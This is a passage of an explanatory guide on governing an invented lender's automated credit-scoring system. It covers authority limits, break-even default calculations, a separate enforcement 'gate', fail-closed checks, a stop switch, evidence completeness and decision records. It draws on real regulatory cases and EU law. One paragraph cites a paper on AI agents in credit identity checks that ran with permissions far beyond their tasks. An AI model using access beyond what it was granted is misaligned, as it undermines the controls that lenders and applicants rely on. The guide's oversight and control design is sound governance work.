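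Han argues that the lender needs more evidence as the system's authority grows. An officer who refuses a loan after reading a summary can explain her own decision, but if the system refuses the loan, the lender has to explain the refusal from whatever the system stored. A lender that can't do this shouldn't let the system refuse loans alone, even if the system approves loans alone without difficulty.

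The board should assign a level of authority to each type of decision, because a single level would give the system too much authority over some decisions and too little over others. It should also check which level the lender uses in practice. If officers approve every prepared contract without opening the file, the system is acting alone, regardless of the level assigned in the policy.

### What a limit can restrict

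The most familiar limit is on the amount. The invented lender's €10,000 limit, like a junior officer's limit, applies to everything the customer would owe the lender after the new loan.

The board can also restrict the system to a band of PDs, which is safer than a band of scores. Suppose the system may refuse alone only if the PD is above 9.5%. When the lender installed the model that scored everyone 20 points lower, this limit would have sent the 1,500 unintended refusals a month to a person, because the applicants' PDs had not changed, whereas a limit written as "below 580" would have allowed them.

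A limit should name the product, so that nobody can use the instalment-loan model for a credit line without asking the board. It can also exclude applicants for whom the model has little relevant data. The invented lender has lent to few people with less than twelve months of credit history, so its system only recommends a decision on them. The board has to make sure that membership of such a group is not a proxy for age or origin. The system's authority can likewise be suspended when evidence is missing or outdated.

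A limit on the size of each loan does not cap total lending when the same error affects many applications. The system approves about 214 loans on a working day, at an average of €5,500, or €1.18 million in total. If a faulty data feed doubled every applicant's recorded income, approvals might rise to 350 a day, each under €10,000. With a daily cap of €1.5 million, the system would stop approving after about 270 loans and refer the rest.

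A refusal commits no money, so a monetary limit cannot restrict refusals and their number needs its own cap. The system refuses about 143 people a day, and the board sets the cap at 200. The mismatched cut-off raised refusals to 214 a day, so this cap would have exposed the fault on the first day even if the limit on PDs had failed.

Finally, the authority needs an expiry date, or it can remain in force after the people who understood why they granted it have left. Han argues that an organisation should renew a system's authority whenever the model, the way its parts work together or the stored evidence changes materially. In one of his credit experiments, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross a policy threshold. The invented lender's authority therefore names a model version and expires when the lender stops using that version.

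### Why approvals and refusals need different limits

A wrong approval costs the lender money, and the possible loss grows with the loan, so a limit on the amount the system can approve works well. The lender also learns of the mistake when the borrower stops paying. A wrong refusal costs the lender only the profit on the loan, and the lender normally never learns that the applicant would have repaid. If a fault makes the system refuse good applicants, the loan book may even look healthier for a while.

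Refusals near the line are also often wrong. Applicants just below 580 have a PD of about 9.5%, so roughly nine in ten would have repaid. The lender refuses them all because it would lose more on the one who defaults than it would earn on the other nine. That is a reasonable business decision, but those nine have good reason to want someone to review their files.

An amount limit does little to protect applicants who are refused. Someone who needs €1,500 to repair the car she drives to work may suffer more from a refusal than someone who wants €20,000 for a new kitchen. For refusals, it makes more sense to restrict the probability of default (PD) band and require a complete file that certainly belongs to the applicant.

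Some lenders might go further and require a person to make every refusal. At the invented lender, this would add 3,000 referrals and require seven more officers, and some refusals need little judgement. If an applicant's verified income can't cover the instalments, a person applying the same rule would usually reach the same result a week later. Approvals can harm applicants too, since a borrower who can't repay is left with debts, fees and a damaged credit record. The board therefore separates refusals under a fixed rule from refusals based on the score, and monitors the score-based refusals more closely.

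### The break-even PD

The calculation behind the lender's refusal line works for any loan. If g is the gain on a repaid loan, l the loss on a default and p the PD, lending pays on average if

(1 − p) × g > p × l

The two sides are equal at the break-even PD:

p* = g / (g + l)

Suppose the lender charges a higher rate on some loans, so that a €10,000 loan earns €800 if the borrower repays and loses €6,000 if the borrower defaults. The break-even default probability, p*, is then 800 / 6,800, or 11.8%, which corresponds to a score of 573. On the standard terms, the same loan earns €600 or loses €5,700, so p* is 9.5%, which corresponds to a score of 580.

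Without credit officers to review applications, a lender would approve those below p* and refuse those above it. When officers are available, the lender must also decide which applications justify their time.

### Which cases are worth referring

Below p*, the system approves the application. The applicant defaults with probability p, and a default costs l, so the expected cost of error is p × l. Above p*, the system refuses. The applicant would have repaid with probability 1 − p, and refusing a good applicant costs g, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × g. At any PD, the expected cost of the automatic decision is the smaller of these two amounts.

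Suppose that a review costs c, and that reviewers correct a share r of the wrong automatic decisions while adding no mistakes of their own. Referring a case then pays if

r × min(p × l, (1 − p) × g) > c

For the €10,000 loan at the higher rate, let a review cost €40 and correct 10% of wrong decisions. The expected cost of a mistake then has to exceed €400:

p × 6,000 > 400, so p > 6.7%

(1 − p) × 800 > 400, so p < 50%

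The lender should refer applicants for review if their probability of default (PD) is between 6.7% and 50%, which corresponds to scores from 515 to 591. The band is wider on the refusal side. At a PD of 30%, the system refuses someone who has a 70% chance of repaying, and a review recovers €56 on average.

The result depends heavily on r. A mistake costs the most at the break-even PD, about €706 (0.118 × 6,000). If reviewers correct less than about 5.7% of mistakes (40 / 706), no referral pays for itself. Many lenders have never measured whether their reviewers do better than that.

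The same calculation suggests that the invented lender refers the wrong range of applicants. For a €10,000 loan on its standard terms, with r still at 10%, the band runs from a PD of 7.0% to 33%, or from a score of 590 down to 535. The lender refers applicants who score from 580 to 599. It therefore pays for reviews near 599 that recover only about €30 each, and refuses applicants at 560 without review, even though reviewing them would be worth the cost.

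The board has decided not to move the band yet. If 1,800 of the 3,000 refused applicants score between 535 and 579, referring them would take four more officers, and nobody at the lender knows r. But the board will let the system refuse applicants on a score for only three more months, so that someone has to come back with an answer.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula includes only the lender's gains and losses, which amounts to valuing the harm to a wrongly refused applicant at zero. For a €2,500 loan on the higher-rate terms, the gain and loss shrink to a quarter but a review still costs €40, so reviewers would have to correct about 23% of mistakes before any referral covered its cost. By this reasoning, applicants for the smallest loans never get a review. If the board instead judged the harm to be worth €500 and added it to the lost gain, the upper end of the band for the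 €10,000 loan would rise from 50% to 69%.

The law can also require a review that the formula wouldn't justify. An applicant with a PD of 60% lies outside the band, but if she contests an automated refusal under Article 22, the lender has to let a person intervene, even if a review of her case isn't worth €40.

The calculation also treats p as correct. If the model gives an applicant a PD of 6% but the true figure is 12%, she falls outside the band, so the system approves her loan without a review and the lender loses €16 on average. A lender should therefore widen the band for applicants whose PDs it trusts less.

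The most fragile assumption may be that reviewers add no mistakes. At a PD of 8%, a review recovers €48 and costs €40, for a net gain of €8. Wrongly rejecting just over 1% of the applicants who would have repaid is enough to eliminate that gain.

For these reasons, the formula is better at exposing a badly placed band than at setting one to the nearest percentage point.

### Keeping the limits outside the model

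A written limit restrains a credit officer, who has read it and can lose her job for breaking it, but software needs a check it can't bypass. The invented lender puts its limits in a small separate program called the gate. The model calculates a probability of default (PD), the policy code proposes an outcome, and the gate either applies it or refers the case. Developers can retrain the model without changing the limits, and a validator can read the gate's code in an afternoon.

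The gate enforces the limit only if the system cannot bypass it. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes AI agents that checked customers' identities for a consumer credit product. The agents ran under service accounts, which are logins for software, with permissions far beyond what any task required. Access reviews found permissions that no role justified. The paper is a first-hand account of a deployment and does not cover loan scores, but a lender could easily give its scoring program excessive permissions too. If that program's login can also issue contracts, a coding error could let it exceed the €10,000 limit.

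At the invented lender, only the gate's login can issue a contract or send a refusal. The scoring program can only write proposals. The engineers also have to find the less visible routes to issuing a contract or refusal, such as the job that processes applications overnight, the screen call-centre staff use and the script someone wrote to clear a backlog.

A gate also enforces whatever limit it is given, even a wrong one. Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026), in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, tested this with invented payment and insurance cases. They gave a program a rule for choosing how to handle each case, then altered the rule before it reached the program. When they reversed the order of two priorities, the program chose a different route in 96 of 576 cases, and in all of them it followed the altered rule exactly. Many of those cases were repeats, with only 32 distinct situations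 among them, but the lesson for a lender doesn't depend on the count. If someone enters the limit as €100,000 instead of €10,000, the gate will approve loans of €25,000. The invented lender therefore has a second person compare the gate's settings with the table the board signed after every change to the settings.

### Checking when the decision takes effect

Suppose Marta applies at 17:50 on a Friday. The system computes her score, and her €9,000 is within the limit, but the identity check is slow. At 18:05 Ilse Brandt sees signs of fraud and cuts the limit to €5,000. The identity check comes back clean at 18:20. A program that reuses the 17:50 result sends the contract even though the amount now exceeds the limit, while one that checks the limit again at 18:20 refers the case to a person.

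Kurz and colleagues built 144 short histories of this kind. In each, a program assessed a case at time 0 and was due to put the result into effect at time 10. Before then, the researchers might withdraw its authority, let the evidence expire, change the configuration or use up the funds. They also withdrew authority at times 9, 10 and 11 to test the boundary. Under their rules, the program should have released 21 cases and blocked 123.

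Two programs that checked the current state at time 10 decided all 144 cases correctly. A program that reused the state from the assessment released 23 of the 123 cases it should have blocked, and wrongly blocked one. Another version, which still checked its authority at the end, made 34 assessment errors and wrongly blocked three cases, but released nothing without authority. For the invented lender, a gate can therefore keep a bad model's decisions below €10,000, but it can't detect that the model's PDs are wrong.

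The lender has to run the check before it commits itself. If Marta can accept the contract by signing it, a lower limit introduced on Saturday comes too late for a contract sent on Friday. The gate therefore runs the check immediately before the lender sends a contract or a refusal notice.

### Limits that several applications share

Marta could also apply for €9,000 on her phone and another €9,000 on her laptop a few seconds later. If the system checks both applications before it records either loan, each one fits under the €10,000 limit, and she receives €18,000. The daily cap of €1.5 million has the same weakness, because two €9,000 loans can both appear to fit when only €10,000 remains.

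The remedy is to check the limit and reserve the money in a single step that no other application can interrupt. When the gate approves Marta's first loan, it adds €9,000 to her total in the same database operation. It then checks her second application against that €9,000 total and refers it to a person.

Kurz and colleagues tested this with two payments of 40 units each, against caps of 70 or 100 units. They varied the order of the checks and bookings, and in some cases withdrew authority or lowered a cap partway through, which gave 624 schedules. The programs that checked and booked in one step gave the right result in all of them. A program that reused an earlier check of the funds but refreshed everything else gave the wrong result in 188 schedules, and one that reused the whole earlier check gave the wrong result in 362.

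The researchers chose and built the test cases, which covered payments and insurance but not loans, so these counts don't measure how often a real bank would make such mistakes. The program that supplied the right answers followed the same specification as the programs under test, so the tests would not have revealed a flaw in it. The paper also appeared in the journal of the first author's institute. The central point still holds, because 40 + 40 exceeds 70 however often such cases occur.

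Even the correct programs ended above the payment cap in 56 schedules, because the researchers lowered the cap after the programs had correctly admitted the payments. Similarly, when Ilse Brandt lowers a limit, she stops new loans but does not undo those the system has already made.

Reservations also have to end, so the gate releases Marta's €9,000 if she doesn't sign within 14 days. If the connection fails while the contract is going out and the system can't tell whether it arrived, the gate keeps the reservation until someone has checked, because sending the contract again could leave her with two. Each application has to wait for the one before it, and Kurz and colleagues did not measure the delay. It hardly matters for the invented lender, which decides about 360 cases a day, but a card company that approves hundreds of purchases a second would have to test it.

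### Holding a case when a check fails

A system fails closed when it holds or refers a case, instead of deciding it, because a required check cannot be completed. Code often does the opposite by accident. For example, a rule might stop an application only if the fraud vendor returns "yes". If the vendor's service times out and returns nothing, the application passes. The rule should instead let an application proceed only if the vendor returns "no".

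The system also lacks the authority to refuse an application without the credit bureau's file, because a refusal is a decision too. If the bureau sends an empty file and the code reads it as a history without any repaid loans, the applicant gets a low score and a refusal. Lenders that think of failing closed as a protection against losses may overlook this error, because a refusal costs them little. The gate must hold the case if the file is missing or empty, if it can't read the daily total, or if it can't store a record of the decision.

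Holding every case would prevent every unauthorised decision, but applicants would never get an answer. Kurz and colleagues therefore want each held case to have a responsible person, a stand-in, a permitted next step, and deadlines for reviewing it and updating the customer. If a deadline passes, the case goes to someone more senior, but the system gains no authority to approve it.

If the credit bureau is unavailable for a day, the invented lender puts about 360 cases on hold, which would take one officer 18 days to work through. The system can process most of them without an officer once the bureau is available again. The lender messages applicants the same day, and any case still on hold after two working days goes to a person.

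### The stop switch

Guda and colleagues explain that Article 14 of the AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have real authority to stop it. For credit scoring, this duty starts in December 2027. The hypothetical lender has already decided who may stop its system, and it also needs a stop switch that works.

The switch is a setting that the gate reads before every decision. If the gate can't read the setting, it treats the system as stopped. Approvals and refusals have separate settings, and the operations manager can change either from a phone without waiting for engineers to install new software. After a stop, cases already in progress go to the manual queue.

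The switch is unlikely to protect the applicant whose case reveals the fault. According to Kurz and colleagues, a stop comes in time only if detecting a problem, notifying someone, assessing it and stopping the system together take no longer than the time left before the decision takes effect. If detection takes 10 minutes, notification 2, assessment 15 and the stop 1, the total is 28 minutes. Marta's contract normally goes out within a minute, so people monitoring the system can protect only later applicants.

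A lender could hold refusal notices until the next working day, which would give staff hours to intercept a faulty batch but make applicants wait a little longer. Holding approvals would cost the lender more, because some applicants would borrow elsewhere.

### The invented lender's authority table

The board signs the table below, and the gate enforces it. Its figures are invented. The table covers unsecured loans of €1,000 to €25,000 scored by version 4 of the model, and the system has no authority over any other product. If more than one row fits a case, the row that gives the system the least authority applies.

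| Decision | Level of authority | Conditions | If a condition fails | Authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a loan of up to €10,000 | Acts alone | PD of 5% or less; instalments no more than 35% of income; customer owes the lender no more than €10,000 in total; automatic approvals no more than €1.5 million that day | Refer to an officer | After 12 months |
| Approve a loan that takes the customer's total above €10,000 | Acts with approval | PD of 5% or less; instalments no more than 35% of income; total no more than €25,000 and within the ceiling for the score band; a senior officer approves | No contract goes out | After 12 months |
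| Set the interest rate | Acts alone on loans it may approve alone; otherwise recommends | Rate comes from the board's current price list | Refer to an officer | When the price list changes |
| Decide on a PD above 5% and up to 9.5% | Recommends | An officer reads the file and decides | Hold until an officer is free | After 12 months |
| Refuse because of the score | Acts alone | PD above 9.5%; file certainly belongs to the applicant; no more than 200 automatic refusals of any kind that day | Refer to an officer | After 3 months |
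| Refuse because instalments would exceed 35% of income | Acts alone | Lender has verified the income and existing debts; no more than 200 automatic refusals of any kind that day | Refer to an officer | After 12 months |
| Decide on an applicant with under 12 months of credit history | Recommends | An officer reads the file and decides | Hold until an officer is free | After 6 months |
| Decide on a case with signs of fraud or a doubtful identity | Assists | System collects the documents; a trained officer decides | Hold | After 12 months |
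| Decide on an applicant who declines or contests an automated decision | Assists | An officer with the power to change the result decides | Hold; manager on duty takes over after two working days | No expiry |
| Approve a loan that breaks a policy rule | None | Only the credit committee may approve it | No contract goes out | Not applicable |
| Any decision with a required check incomplete, the stop switch on or the authority expired | None | Not applicable | Hold or refer | Not applicable |

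## Deciding what evidence a score needs before it may decide

The gate at the invented lender holds a case when a required check is incomplete, so the board has to decide which checks to require. It can't base that decision on the scores, because the model still returns a score when an applicant's income is blank, three months old or copied from another person's file, and that score looks no different from one based on a complete and correct file.

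Evidence is complete when every input and check the policy requires for a decision is present, verified to the required level, current and tied to the right applicant. The invented lender also requires the evidence to be consistent and within the range of the model's training data. All figures about the lender and its applicants are invented.

### Six tests and what a failure should cause

| Test | Example of a failure | What the system does |
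|---|---|---|
| Present | The applicant left the rent field empty | Asks her for the figure |
| Present | The credit bureau's service timed out | Holds the case and tries again |
| Verified | She declares an income of €2,600, but no salary payment supports it | Asks for a payslip, and refers the case if the payslip doesn't settle the matter |
| Current | Her income evidence is older than the policy allows | Asks her to renew it |
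| Consistent | She declares rent of €300, but her bank transactions show €780 | Refers the case |
| Tied to this applicant | The bureau's file matches her name and birth date but not her address | Holds the case until a trained officer has found the right file |
| Within the training range | She enters an income of €40,000 a month, and the training data stopped at €9,000 | Refers the case |

None of these failures leads straight to a refusal, because the system may refuse an applicant only when the evidence is complete and counts against her. If she ignores two requests over 14 days to state how much rent she pays, an officer refuses the application and tells her that the rent figure was missing. It would be false to tell her that she was too great a risk, since nobody has assessed her risk.

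The lender stores a separate result for each test. *Distance from the Truth* (Lessard, Blackburn and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single "verified" flag hides what is still unresolved. An officer who sees only that verification failed can't tell whether to ask for a payslip or look for another person's file. The paper adds that genuine evidence may belong to someone else, and that two vendors repeating the same error do not confirm each other. It concerns merchants who want to accept card payments, comes from a company that sells such checks, and contains no results, but these distinctions hold for loans too.

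The range test addresses a weakness of tree models. If the highest income threshold across all the trees is €6,000 a month, the model treats incomes of €6,001 and €40,000 the same. The larger figure may be a real income or an annual salary typed into a monthly field, and an officer can find out which with one phone call.

### When a blank carries information

Some missing data does no harm, because the developers built the model to handle it. In XGBoost, each question in a tree has a default branch for applicants whose answer is blank, and the program chooses the branch that best fits past loans. Logistic regression can't compute with a blank, so developers have to fill it in, often with the average.

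The default branch works only if a blank means the same thing as it did in training. For example, the number of months since an applicant's last missed payment was blank in the lender's training data for people who had never missed one, so the software learned to send blanks to the low-risk side. An applicant who has missed two payments normally gets a PD of 11.5% and a score of 574. If the bureau's feed drops the field, the model treats him as someone who has always paid. His PD falls to 3.1%, his score rises to 614, and the system approves him.

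The lender's code records why a value is missing. The model accepts a blank if the event never happened or the bureau confirmed that it has no file, because the training data contained plenty of such cases. A blank for any other reason, such as a service failure or an applicant declining to answer, stops the decision.

The policy must require certain data even if the model predicts well without it. If the model ranks applicants almost as accurately without income, its developers could reasonably leave income out, since payment history may already carry most of the same information. But the lender still needs to know income to judge whether the applicant can afford the instalment. It therefore keeps one list for the model, stating which inputs may be blank and why, and another for the policy, naming the five items the system must have before it may decide: identity, income, expenses, existing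 debts and a reply from the credit bureau.

### Housing costs of zero at Commonwealth Bank

A value can be missing even though the field contains a number. Commonwealth Bank of Australia used an automated calculator to assess whether applicants could afford a personal overdraft. From July 2011 to September 2015, a programming error made it ignore the housing and living expenses that some applicants had declared, according to *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties* (2016) from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates consumer credit. The calculator set these applicants' housing expenses to $0 and took their living expenses from a benchmark that was sometimes far below what they had declared.

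The bank approved 9,577 people it would otherwise have declined and gave another 1,152 a higher limit than it should have. Commonwealth Bank (2016) put the number affected at about 11,000, fewer than 2% of its personal overdraft customers. Some customers had declared expenses greater than their income. After surveillance by ASIC, the bank found the error in an internal review and reported it. It paid A$180,000 under four infringement notices, which is not an admission of guilt, and said it would write off about A$2.5 million. The wrong approvals averaged about 190 a month, which may help explain why they continued for four years.

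The same error would have a large effect at the invented lender. Suppose an applicant earns €1,900 a month, pays €900 in rent, €800 in living expenses and €150 on existing loans, and wants a loan with a €224 instalment. She would be €174 short every month. If her rent were set to zero, she would appear to have €726 to spare.

A test for missing data has to check the values that the calculation used. A test for empty fields on the application form would not have caught the bank's error, because the applicants had declared their expenses. The test should also treat a zero as missing until something explains it. Some people pay no rent, for example because they live with their parents, so the invented lender asks them to confirm this and checks their bank transactions for housing payments.

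### Wrong scores from Equifax

Evidence can also be wrong even when it arrives on time and looks plausible. On 17 March 2022 Equifax, a US credit bureau, changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. Some models then computed date-based features from a fixed date instead of the current one. The error lasted until 8 April. Equifax concluded that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 had lost 25 points or more, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025).

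The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, found that Equifax had put "test code" into live use, and that thousands of people may have received worse credit terms as a result. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The $15 million penalty covered failures to investigate and correct errors in credit reports as well as the scores, according to Fortune's *CFPB fines Equifax for credit reporting problems* (2025).

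The effect of 25 points depends on the scale. At the invented lender, an applicant who should score 600 would score 575, and her apparent PD would rise from 5% to 11%. The system would refuse her automatically, even though every item on the policy's list was present.

A lender that built its own score from the bureau's data might have had the same problem, because Equifax also sold some of the incorrect features. The best defence is to recompute a few features from the dates in the raw file. If the last missed payment was on 1 February and today is 5 April, the feature should be two months. If it isn't, the lender should stop using the feed. A lender that receives only a score can't make this check. It may notice that everyone's scores have fallen, but only after it has refused some people.

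A second Equifax error in March 2022 duplicated certain disputed debts in 46,400 files. The company corrected the error on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. A consistency test can detect such duplicates within a single file, because two debts with the same creditor, date and amount are probably one debt.

### The evidence EU law requires

EU law sets some of the evidence a lender needs. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive, requires a thorough assessment, in the consumer's interest, of whether the consumer can repay. The lender must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and must verify that information appropriately, where necessary against independently verifiable documents. It may grant credit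 only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the obligations as agreed.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on credit agreements for consumers* (2023) gives no figure for "likely", and a low PD doesn't settle the question. The directive's preamble refers to both the ability and the propensity to repay. Someone who has always paid on time can have a good score even if their budget can't cover another instalment.

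According to the preamble, the information should be complete, and should cover at least income, the household's living expenses and existing debts. This exposes a gap in the invented lender's policy. Its 35% rule compares instalments with income, so it treats an applicant who pays €300 in rent like one who pays €1,100. The board therefore adds a condition to the authority table. After housing, living expenses and all instalments, an applicant must have at least €100 a month left. Marta pays €780 in rent and €850 in living expenses, so her result is

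2,600 − 780 − 850 − 310 − 224 = €436

Article 18 also limits the evidence. The information must be necessary and proportionate to the nature, duration, value and risks of the loan. The lender may not use social networks as a source or include special categories of data, such as health data. The GDPR allows some automated decisions based on health data if the applicant explicitly consents, but Article 18 contains no such exception.

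If a lender assessed the consumer incorrectly, it can't later cancel the contract or change it to her disadvantage for that reason, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information.

### Germany and the Netherlands

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and Germany's version changes how a lender should treat missing evidence. Until 20 November 2026, a German lender could make an ordinary consumer loan if it had no substantial doubts about the borrower's creditworthiness, according to the business website Mittelstandcafe (2026), a secondary source. From that date, repayment has to be likely, a standard that previously applied only to property loans. A lender that knew nothing about an applicant's expenses might have argued under the old rule that it had no reason for doubt, but it will find it much harder to argue that repayment is likely without that information.

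A new provision in Germany also bars probability scores that use, among other things, a person's age, sex, name, address or payments into and out of a bank account. Mittelstandcafe advises lenders to examine how far this applies to models they build themselves. If it covers such models, and the invented lender operated in Germany, its model could no longer use Marta's bank transactions. The lender would still need evidence of her income and expenses, and those transactions are an obvious source. Because it has separate lists for the model and the policy, it could presumably remove the transactions from the score and keep them for the affordability calculation.

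The Dutch debate is about how much of this information lenders must verify. The existing rules require verification, for example with payslips, for loans of €1,000 or more. Mondaq reports that a draft decree of December 2025 replaced this threshold with a duty to verify where necessary and proportionate. By October 2026 the decree required lenders to always verify all the information they request, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Status CCD II* (2026). The House of Representatives adopted a motion asking for risk-based verification, but the stricter text stands until the government amends it. Loyens & Loeff did not expect the implementing act before 17 December, so the Netherlands has missed the directive's starting date.

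A duty to verify everything is easy to understand and supervise, but a €5 check could consume the whole profit on a €100 purchase. On a €9,000 loan, the same check is trivial next to a possible loss of €5,130. The duty could also encourage lenders to request less information, since they would have to verify whatever they requested. The invented lender verifies income and debts for every loan. For rent, it accepts the applicant's figure on loans of up to €10,000 if her bank transactions don't contradict it, and asks for the rental contract on larger loans.

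### Must a lender use the expenses an applicant declares?

ASIC tested this question in court and lost. It sued Westpac in March 2017, alleging that the bank's automated system had relied on a benchmark, the Household Expenditure Measure, and disregarded the living expenses that home-loan applicants had declared. On 13 August 2019, Justice Perram held that a lender "may do what it wants in the assessment process" (ASIC, 2019), though he noted that other parts of the law penalise lenders if unsuitable loans result. He also found that Westpac had taken declared expenses into account, because another rule in its system compared them with income.

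The Full Federal Court dismissed ASIC's appeal on 26 June 2020 by two judges to one. The case covered 261,987 loan applications from December 2011 to March 2015 (Hilder and Standen, 2020, *ASIC's appeal against the Wagyu and Shiraz responsible lending decision has failed*). Justice Gleeson held that a lender may choose its inquiries and checks if they are reasonable, and may choose how to use the results if it really assesses whether the loan is unsuitable for that consumer. Justice Lee saw a practical difficulty in ASIC's argument, because ASIC accepted that a lender need not use everything it collects, but the Act did not specify which items the lender had to use to avoid a penalty. Justice Middleton dissented, according to QLS Proctor. ASIC (2020) decided not to appeal further, citing the time it would take in difficult economic circumstances.

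The ruling gives lenders less freedom than Justice Perram's phrase suggests. Westpac had deliberately chosen a benchmark and kept a second rule that used the declared figures. Commonwealth Bank's calculator dropped those figures by mistake and set housing costs to zero. The Commonwealth Bank matter ended with infringement notices, so it is uncertain how a court would have treated it.

ASIC partly won a later case against Money3, a car-finance lender whose staff could use a table of minimum living expenses if a borrower declared less (Mondaq, *Responsible lending in the spotlight*). In September 2025, the Federal Court found that on five loans Money3 had not used the bank-statement data it held to make reasonable inquiries about living expenses or to verify them. The court later imposed penalties of A$1.55 million (ASIC, *Federal Court orders Money3 to pay $1.55 million penalty*, 2026). But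 ASIC failed to show that the figures in the table were arbitrary (ASIC, *Court delivers ruling in Money3 responsible lending case*, 2025). The law firm Allens concludes that a lender should apply such default figures only after it has made inquiries and checked the borrower's situation.

The Australian rulings don't bind a lender in the EU, and Westpac's argument would probably be weaker there because Article 18 names expenses as part of the basis for the assessment. The invented lender uses the highest of the applicant's declared expenses, the expenses visible in their bank transactions, and a benchmark for their household size. This protects applicants who underestimate their spending but is unfair to those who live on very little, so they can ask an officer to use their actual figures.

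### Applicants with thin credit files

A strict evidence rule can shut out people who would repay. About 300 of the lender's monthly applicants have less than twelve months of credit history. Some are young, some have recently moved to the country, and others have never borrowed. If the lender required twelve months of history and 8% of this group would default, it would refuse about 276 people a month who would have repaid.

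Article 18 does not oblige a lender to accept applicants with short credit histories. It does prohibit basing the assessment only on credit history, so a clean history alone is not enough evidence for a loan. Because the lender must also look at income and expenses, it can use them as evidence when the history is short. At the invented lender, the officer who decides these cases looks for other evidence too, such as a year of rent paid on time.

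The model can't help the officer much. If the lender has made 400 loans to such people and 32 defaulted, the observed default rate is 8%. That is below the break-even PD of 9.5%, but with so few loans the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.3% to 10.7%. The lender can't tell whether lending to this group makes or loses money, and if it refuses them all, it won't get the repayment data it needs to find out.

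The lender could find out by making 50 additional small loans a month to thin-file applicants whose income clearly covers the instalments. If these average €1,500 and the true PD is 10.7%, it loses about €0.74 per €100, or roughly €560 a month. After 20 months it would have made 1,400 loans to the group in total. If 8% of those default, the interval narrows to between 6.6% and 9.4%, which is below the break-even point. The test would cost at most about €11,000 if the PD stays within the original range, which seems a low price for the answer. But at that 8% rate around 80 of the new borrowers would default, and the calculation leaves out the harm to them, which keeping the loans small would limit.

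### The cost of asking for more

The preamble to the directive ties the evidence to the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, under which an organisation may process only the personal data it needs. A cautious lender may want to require more evidence when some is missing or doubtful, but data that might merely be useful one day doesn't meet that standard. For example, a student who wants €1,000 for a laptop should not have to hand over two years of bank transactions.

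Long lists also produce more false failures. If a policy requires twelve items and each check fails by mistake in 1% of cases, 11% of applications will have at least one false failure, assuming the failures are independent. That is about 1,140 cases a month, enough to occupy nearly three officers. With five items, the number of cases falls to 490.

The invented lender keeps an item of evidence only if someone can name a decision it would change. To test how much bank history it needed, the lender reran 5,000 past applications with twelve months of transactions instead of three. The outcome changed in 20, so it kept three months. Longer records may be more useful for people with irregular incomes, so the lender asks self-employed applicants for twelve months.

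### A good score with expired income evidence

Pavel began an application on 3 September and gave the lender access to his bank transactions, but did not finish it. He returns on 7 December and asks for €8,000 over 36 months. The form has kept his September income, and the model uses it. His PD is 3.0% and his score is 615, so the policy code proposes an approval. The gate then reads the results of the completeness tests.

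| Evidence | Requirement | Found on 7 December | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Checked in this session | Passport and live photograph match | Pass |
| Credit bureau file | No more than 7 days old; name, birth date and address match | Fetched today; all three match | Pass |
| Existing debts | Declared debts agree with the bureau file | €280 a month in both | Pass |
| Income and expenses | Bank transactions no more than 45 days old | Income of €2,400, rent of €450 and living expenses of €600, all read 95 days ago | Expired |
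| Model inputs | Within the training range; no unexplained blanks | All within range | Pass |

The loan is under €10,000 and the score is well above 600, but the gate holds the case. Pavel sees a request on his screen to renew access to his bank account, which takes him three minutes.

The 45-day limit is a compromise. If 1.5% of applicants suffer a serious fall in income in any given month, about 2% of incomes will be out of date after 45 days and nearly 5% after 95. A one-week limit would catch more changes, but it would make many honest applicants repeat a step because they had gone on holiday.

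The new transactions show that Pavel has worked part-time since October and now earns €1,450. The system recalculates everything that depends on income, including the score, which falls only to 603. Income has little weight in the model, and Pavel has never missed a payment, so he would still pass on the score alone.

His new instalment would be €254. With the €280 he already pays, that comes to 37% of his income, above the 35% limit. Spreading the loan over 48 months would lower the instalment to €199 and the share to 33%, which the old policy would have accepted. But after rent and living expenses he would still be €79 short every month:

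1,450 − 450 − 600 − 280 − 199 = −€79

The evidence is now complete and verified, so the system may refuse the 36-month loan on its own under the 35% rule. If the system had sent the contract based on the first score, the lender could not have used the outdated income figure as a reason to cancel it. Pavel had hidden nothing, and the figure he gave in September was correct at the time.

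## Recording the decision and giving the applicant the true reasons

In 2026, the system refuses Pavel's application for €8,000 over 36 months because his instalments would take 37% of his income. Suppose he complains in December 2028. By then the lender has replaced its model, raised the limit on instalments to 40% and switched to another credit bureau. A reviewer who put his old application through the current system would find that 37% is within the limit, but that would not show whether the lender treated him properly in 2026.

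She needs the decision record, which is the stored data she can use to reconstruct what the lender decided, which inputs and versions it used, and under whose authority it acted. All figures about the lender and its applicants are invented.

### What a reviewer needs two years later

| What the reviewer needs | Pavel's record |
|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | Income €1,450, rent €450, living expenses €600 and existing instalments €280 a month; the September income of €2,400, marked as expired |
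| Sources and times | Credit bureau file fetched at 19:31 on 7 December 2026; bank transactions read at 19:42 |
| Versions | Model 4, feature code 4.3, decision policy 12 |
| Score | PD 4.5%, score 603; an earlier result of 615, marked as based on expired income |
| Rules and results | Score at least 600: pass. Instalments at most 35% of income: fail, at 37%. At least €100 left each month: fail, €134 short |
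| Authority | The row of the board's table that allows refusals under the 35% rule; income and debts verified; 131 automatic refusals that day, under the cap of 200 |
| Override | None; no officer saw the case |
| Notice | The exact text, and the time the lender sent it |

The lender has to store the figures themselves, because if the record only pointed to the bank feed, the reviewer would get whatever the feed returns in 2028. The record can identify the model, feature code and policy by version number, as long as the lender archives every version. The reviewer can then load version 4, enter Pavel's stored inputs and get 603 again. If she gets a different score, such as 611, either the record or the archive is wrong.

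Reproducing a score doesn't show that the decision was sound. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that many logs contain enough information to replay a decision but too little to judge it. Commonwealth Bank's calculator would have repeated its housing-cost error on every rerun. A reviewer could find that error only by comparing the figures in the calculation with those the applicant had declared, so Pavel's record keeps both.

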